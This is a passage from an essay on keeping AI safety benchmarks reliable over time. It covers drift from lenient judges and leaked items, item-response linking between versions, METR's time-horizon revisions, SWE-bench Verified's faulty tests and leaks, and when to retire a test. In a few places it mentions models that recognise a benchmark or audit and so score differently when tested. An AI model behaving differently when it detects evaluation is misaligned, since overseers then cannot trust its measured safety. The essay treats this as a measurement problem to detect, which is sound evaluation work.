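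**Incident rates** are the furthest removed from the test. If a model behaves well in the test but causes harm in use, its users will still report the harm. But serious incidents are uncommon, and the keeper would need about 220 in the first year to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of one quarter by the next. The count also depends on how many people use the model and who has to report. The EU's AI Act requires serious-incident reporting for high-risk systems, and a new duty like this can raise the number of reports even if the models haven't changed. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 NIST report that found monitoring after release to be much less developed than testing before it.

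### Checking a measure without seeing the quantity

Each of these anchors is itself a measurement that someone has to check. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, describes the difficulty. Early physicists wanted to know the temperature but could see only the height of a liquid in a tube, so they needed a rule linking the two. They couldn't test the rule without already knowing the temperature. Philosophers of science call this the coordination problem. For a benchmark, the score corresponds to the height of the liquid, and the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests corresponds to the temperature.

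In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind to see which kind agreed best. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different pressures, so he preferred air. This test would have missed an error that all air thermometers shared, just as comparing a benchmark with its copies misses a shift that they all share. But it was enough to rule out a poor standard, and physicists later corrected the air thermometer using the theory of heat.

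Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People begin with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. Laboratories did this with the kilogram. They used the IPK to measure the Planck constant, and now use that constant to measure the IPK's mass.

The philosopher Eran Tal has studied what metrologists do when their instruments disagree. On his account, calibration means modelling each instrument, including its known faults and surroundings, and checking whether the corrected results agree within their uncertainties. If they do not, one of the instruments may have an unrecognised error, or the two may be measuring different quantities. Metrologists cannot tell which from the readings alone. PTB found an error in its analysis. Epoch's 17-point gap may come from a fault in the index, or from a difference between ability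 on benchmarks and ability at work.

Wittgenstein's remark about the standard metre seems to rule out asking whether a standard is correct while it is the standard. Saul Kripke disagreed in *Naming and Necessity*. Suppose someone points to the bar in Paris and declares that a metre is its length at that moment. The speaker has used the bar to pick out a length. The bar could have been warmer that day and therefore longer, and it may shrink tomorrow, but "a metre" will still mean the length the speaker picked out.

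If Kripke is right, a keeper can use a benchmark to pick out a tendency in 2023 and later discover that the benchmark no longer measures it. But this method works for the metre bar because the bar has one length, which other objects can share. A set of 1,000 harmful requests may pick out several tendencies, such as caution about certain words, knowledge of chemistry, and concern for people who might get hurt. These may occur together in one year's models but not in the next year's.

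### Does safety have a stable quantity?

Perrier gives reasons to doubt that safety is a single quantity. Physical measurement relies on well-established rules, such as that two lengths laid end to end add up, while attributes like alignment are at best partly overlapping or ill-defined and can vary greatly with context. Claude Sonnet 4.5's near-perfect record on blackmail and its lapses elsewhere are what we would expect if "safety" were a loose name for many separate habits. But the scores are also consistent with safety being a single quantity that the blackmail test measured poorly.

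The case for a physical anchor is better for narrower quantities. Whether a set of instructions would produce a nerve agent is a question of chemistry, and the answer will be the same in 2036. A keeper could define the tested property as the chance that a model gives working instructions for any of 50 named poisons to a person of a stated skill level. Changes in public opinion would then not matter, and chemists could check the scorer. This would properly anchor one part of a safety benchmark, but not the parts that cover harassment or manipulation, where the harm depends on how people react.

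For the rest, the keeper has to rely on agreement among different methods. Gasser and colleagues recommend this, arguing that no single measure captures a complex system. The kilogram offers some support, because laboratories around the world work from a consensus of imperfect experiments. But the Kibble balance and the silicon sphere depend on very different physics, and well-tested theory predicts that they should agree, whereas no theory predicts how a refusal rate should relate to an audit or an incident rate.

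Methods can also be less independent than they look. The institute in Chinese Taipei took most of the data for its silicon sphere from PTB and used reference samples that PTB had calibrated, so an error at PTB could affect both results. In AI testing, the same few models may score the benchmark, run the automated audit and write the training data. A model that recognises a benchmark may also recognise an audit, in which case both results will be wrong in the same way.

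The cost of this overlap is easy to calculate. If *k* methods each have an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, their average has an error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

With σ at 5 points and ρ at 0.5, five methods reduce the error to 3.9 points, and adding more cannot bring it below 3.5. Two methods with unrelated errors are enough to reach 3.5. A keeper who can afford one more check should therefore choose the one that has the least in common with the benchmark, even if it is somewhat noisier than the alternatives. For a refusal benchmark, that would be the incident rate, if there were enough incidents to count.

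## Correcting old scores, linking to a new version or retiring the test

A keeper who has confirmed a shift must decide what to do about scores that people already rely on. The keeper can correct the scores, widen their stated uncertainty, retire the benchmark, or link it to a new version. The choice depends mainly on how much the keeper knows about the size, cause and date of the shift.

Metrologists faced this decision in 2015, after the BIPM found that its as-maintained unit was off by 35 µg. CIPM (2015) set out the response, in nearly the same words as CCM (2015):

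- The BIPM would update the certificates it had issued for one-kilogram standards from 2003 to 2013.
- National institutes would use the updated values from then on, and take appropriate action about informing their own customers and correcting their certificates.
- Laboratories would revise their measurements of the Planck constant, which was about to define the kilogram.
- Published key comparisons, the formal tests of how well laboratories agree, would stay as they were. A working group would advise on linking later results to them.

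There is a good reason to treat certificates and comparisons differently, though neither committee gave one. A certificate gives a mass, which includes the whole error, whereas a comparison gives differences between laboratories, so any error they share cancels out. The cancellation was not quite complete for laboratories with certificates from different years, because their errors differed slightly. The institutes' stated uncertainties for one-kilogram calibrations ranged from 28 to 1,850 µg, so an error of 35 µg was serious for those with the smallest uncertainties but trivial for those with the largest.

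The same distinction applies to a benchmark whose judge has become more lenient. If the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, all the scores are too high but the ranking is still correct. A leak favours only some models, so the keeper has to correct the ranking too.

### Dating the shift

The BIPM could correct its old certificates because it had a mathematical model of how the error grew between 1992 and 2014. Without the model, staff would have known the error only at the start and end of that period, and a certificate from 2008 could have needed almost any correction between zero and 35 µg.

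Suppose a benchmark showed no shift in January 2024 and a shift of 4 points in January 2026. The right correction for a score from January 2025 depends on what happened in between:

| History | Correction |
|---|---|
| The whole shift came in early 2024 | −4 points |
| The shift grew steadily | −2 points |
| The whole shift came in late 2025 | None |

A keeper who knows nothing more can treat every value from 0 to 4 points as equally likely. The correction is then −2 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4/√12, or about 1.2 points. Combining this with a chance error of 1.3 points in the original score gives the corrected score a standard uncertainty of 1.8 points.

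Knowing why scores drifted usually makes them easier to correct. If the judge changed, the keeper can re-mark the stored answers instead of modelling the change. If items leaked, the correction depends on when each developer collected its training data, so two models tested on the same day may need different corrections.

When the fault is in the calculation, old scores can be corrected simply by fixing the formula and recalculating, without working out when anything drifted. METR did this with its time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March 2026. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less (METR, 2026).

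Stating a wider uncertainty is appropriate when the keeper knows that an error exists but not its direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post, did this for the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Including their uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%, which is far too little to cover an error that affected all the times together. If that error were as large as the usual spread between people, it would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time was much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every variation, because a factor common to all the horizons doesn't affect their growth rate.

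### How linking works

Linking estimates what a model tested only on the new version would have scored on the old one. The keeper can't simply compare average scores, because the models and the items may both have changed. An item-response model separates the two. In its simplest form, the chance *p* that model *j* refuses request *i* is given by

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = θⱼ − bᵢ

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, and b is the request's difficulty, meaning how hard it is to get a model to refuse it. The left side is the log-odds of a refusal. If θ is 1.39, the model refuses a request with b = 0 about 80% of the time and one with b = 1.39 half the time.

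Adding the same number to every θ and every b changes none of the predictions, just as adding the same mass to every cylinder changed none of the differences between them. Each version therefore has its own arbitrary zero. To line them up, the keeper can proceed as follows:

1. Keep some old items in the new version, or run the same check models on both versions.
2. Fit the item-response model to each version separately.
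3. Find the average difference between the two estimates of each shared item's difficulty, or of each check model's tendency. This is the shift between the scales.
4. Drop any shared item whose difference is far from the others, and recalculate the shift.
5. Apply the shift to the results from the new version, then use the old items' difficulties to convert them into old-version scores.

In an invented example, an old model took the old version of the test and a new model took the new version. The versions share five requests, and the keeper has run each model often enough to know its refusal rate on each request. The new model's true θ is 0.5 higher than the old model's, but request E has leaked.

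| Shared request | Old model refuses | New model refuses | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62.2% | 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 71.2% | 0.5 |
| C | 70% | 79.4% | 0.5 |
| D | 80% | 86.8% | 0.5 |
| E (leaked) | 60% | 96.8% | 3.0 |

The average rise is 1.0, twice the true value. On a typical old request that the old model refused 80% of the time, the link predicts that the new model would refuse 91.6% of the time, when the right figure is 86.8%. The keeper would also conclude that all the new requests were harder than they are, so every later model tested on them would get a θ that is 0.5 too high. Dropping E from the link corrects both errors.

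This check relies on most of the shared items being sound. If four of the five had leaked equally, the clean one would look like the exception, and dropping it would make the link worse. BIPM staff faced the same problem when they chose the assumption that made their working standards look most stable.

The keeper can avoid this problem by linking through check models trained before publication, but needs enough of them. Costa recommends re-running a panel of open-weight models that covers the old range of scores and several model families. Costa also cites simulations in which small or clustered groups of models made item-response results unstable.

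### Version changes in current benchmarks

METR's change of version in January 2026 is unusually well documented. In announcing Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) reported adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and editing 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. Only 102 tasks stayed exactly the same. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models and published old and new values side by side. Seven models in its table have both, given here in minutes:

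| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

On the new version, horizons fell for the weaker of the seven shared models and rose for the stronger ones. Their geometric mean fell by only 4%, so someone who linked the versions with a single factor would have thought them interchangeable. Costa fitted a line to the seven models' horizons on a logarithmic scale and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version corresponds to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes this to new tasks with a slightly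 different spread of difficulty.

METR also changed its testing software, and measured the effect separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR concluded that the software explained a relatively small share of the overall change.

The link to the oldest models is weaker. METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it combined their old values with the new values for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. But the values for the weakest models it re-tested fell by 35% and 57%. If re-testing would also have lowered the values for the three older models, the combined trend should be steeper. Some old models were no longer publicly available, which is a good reason to store check models early.

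Even a well-linked scale can have uneven steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted an item-response model to METR's 228 tasks. They let a task's difficulty for AI vary flexibly with the time it takes humans. Difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

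By May 2026 METR was warning that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, from Kinniment and colleagues, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model can be much better at coding than at this kind of judgement, so linking the old and new versions through a single ability parameter, θ, might not suit both skills.

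Other benchmarks have changed even more between versions. MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in its items, answer options and reasoning demands, so Costa treats the comparison between them as a stress test of linking methods rather than a true link. ARC-AGI moved from puzzles to games in its third version.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of its faulty tests and leaked solutions. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, so a single correction could not fix both. Of the 138 problems in OpenAI's audit, 35.5% had tests that accepted only one particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

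The two faults also interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning drew on release notes from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, while the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The 31 successes may not all have come from leaks, but there are enough of them to make a gain of that size uninformative.

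Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed". Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks and substantially upgraded its testing software in February 2026, so two scores published under the benchmark's name may not be comparable.

### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, give seven reasons to retire a benchmark:

- Top models score close to the maximum.
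- Items have leaked into training data.
- The mix of answers is unbalanced, so a model can score well by always giving the common one.
- Too many of the stored answers are wrong.
- The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it.
- The test rests on assumptions that no longer hold.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

One suggestion is to repair a benchmark that has leaked items or unbalanced answers, and usually to retire it completely if the task is obsolete or its assumptions have failed. If some of the answers are wrong, the choice depends on how many. An analysis of MMLU found errors in 6.49% of all questions but in 57% of the virology questions it examined, so dropping virology would be more reasonable than dropping the whole benchmark.

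San Joaquin and colleagues set no thresholds and present the list as open-ended guidance. The list has no separate entry for benchmarks that have become less reliable because developers tuned models to score well on them, or for models that recognise the test. They say a retirement notice should include the reasons and evidence, the parts of the benchmark that remain valid, guidance on reading past results, and a replacement if there is one. They would also let regulators or industry panels retire a benchmark, because a developer has little incentive to abandon a test on which its models do well.

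The *Benchmark Health Index* puts numbers on part of this decision. It covers 158 benchmarks, using scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026, and combines three measures with roughly equal weights:

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Counts pairs of models whose scores differ clearly, and measures the spread of scores | Whether real ability causes the differences |
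| Anti-saturation | Measures the room left above current scores, giving more weight to capable models, with a small allowance for the recent trend | Whether leaks or faulty items produced the scores |
| Impact | Measures how much of the field's total capability belongs to models that report a score | Wear caused by that popularity |

Humanity's Last Exam ranks first in the index, with 0.685 out of 1, and the arithmetic test GSM8k ranks 140th, with 0.220. Seven benchmarks widely regarded as saturated averaged 0.225, while five still in active use averaged 0.605. This comparison was offered only as a check of face validity. The gap is unsurprising because the two groups were partly defined by ceiling effects and use in recent reports, both of which the index measures.

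The index is useful for finding tests that no longer separate models, but it detects drift poorly. If a leak raised every model's score by 4 points, the spread would stay the same and the overall index would fall by only about 0.014. If the leak helped only the strongest models, the spread would widen and the benchmark would rate higher on discrimination. The index also underrates safety tests because it penalizes saturation. A refusal benchmark on which every model scores 98% would rate poorly, yet a new model that scored 90% on it would deserve immediate attention.

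### How often to replace the items

Frequent replacement limits leakage and wear, but each link adds error. Suppose a keeper writes 1,000 new requests every year and links each new set to the previous year's set with a standard error of 1.8 points. After four independent links, the standard error between the first and last versions is 1.8 × √4, or 3.6 points, which is almost as large as the 4-point shift caused by leaking a fifth of the items.

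Drawing all the sets at random from one original pool avoids this accumulation because the error between any two sets stays at about 1.8 points, but the pool is limited.

For safety testing, the best compromise is probably to use a newer set for the headline result while still running the frozen one on check models and a few new models each year. Running both costs more than running only one, but a keeper who drops the old test completely may be unable to rebuild the record later, once companies have withdrawn the models needed to link it.

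### A decision for the refusal benchmark

Suppose last year's model scored 78.0% on the 1,000 harmful requests and this year's scores 84.6%. The keeper has found both of the faults from the first worked example, a more lenient judge and 200 leaked requests. The keeper re-marks last year's stored answers with today's judge, then removes the leaked requests from both models' results:

| Calculation | Last year's model | This year's model |
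|---|---|---|
| As first calculated | 78.0% | 84.6% |
| Both marked by today's judge | 82.0% | 84.6% |
| Without the 200 leaked requests | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The apparent gain of 6.6 points has disappeared. The keeper knows both causes and can recalculate every score, so correcting the scores is better than widening their uncertainty. The keeper has no reason to retire the benchmark yet, because 800 usable requests remain. But the remaining public requests could leak too, so the keeper should prepare another set from the original random draw and run the check models on both sets before switching.

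The keeper should leave the original figures on record, mark them as superseded, and publish the following alongside the corrected score. The ranges are 95% intervals, and the last two assume a correlation of 0.5 between models' marks on the same items.

| What to publish | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corrected score | 82.0% ± 2.7 points, on 800 requests |
| Change since last year's model | 0.0 ± 2.7 points |
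| Corrected gap between public and sealed sets, D | +0.4 ± 3.6 points, with one check model |
| Judge | Version and date; marks 95% of refusals and 30% of compliant answers as refusals |
| Estimated true refusal rate | 80% |
| Items removed | 200, with the evidence that they leaked |
| Set-up | Benchmark version, prompts, software and settings |
| Not tested | Training on look-alike requests; whether the model recognised the test |

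Correcting for the judge's error rates gives an estimated true rate of (82 − 30)/(95 − 30). If D had instead stayed well above zero with no known cause, the keeper could not have justified a precise correction. It would then be better to publish the score and the unexplained gap together, and stop using the benchmark for release decisions until someone finds the cause.

The keeper should also publish the conditions for retiring the test before they arise, so that nobody can choose them to suit a particular model. This benchmark might be retired if it has fewer than 500 usable requests, if D is above 3.6 points two years running with no explanation, or if a blind audit finds a clear difference between two models with equal scores.
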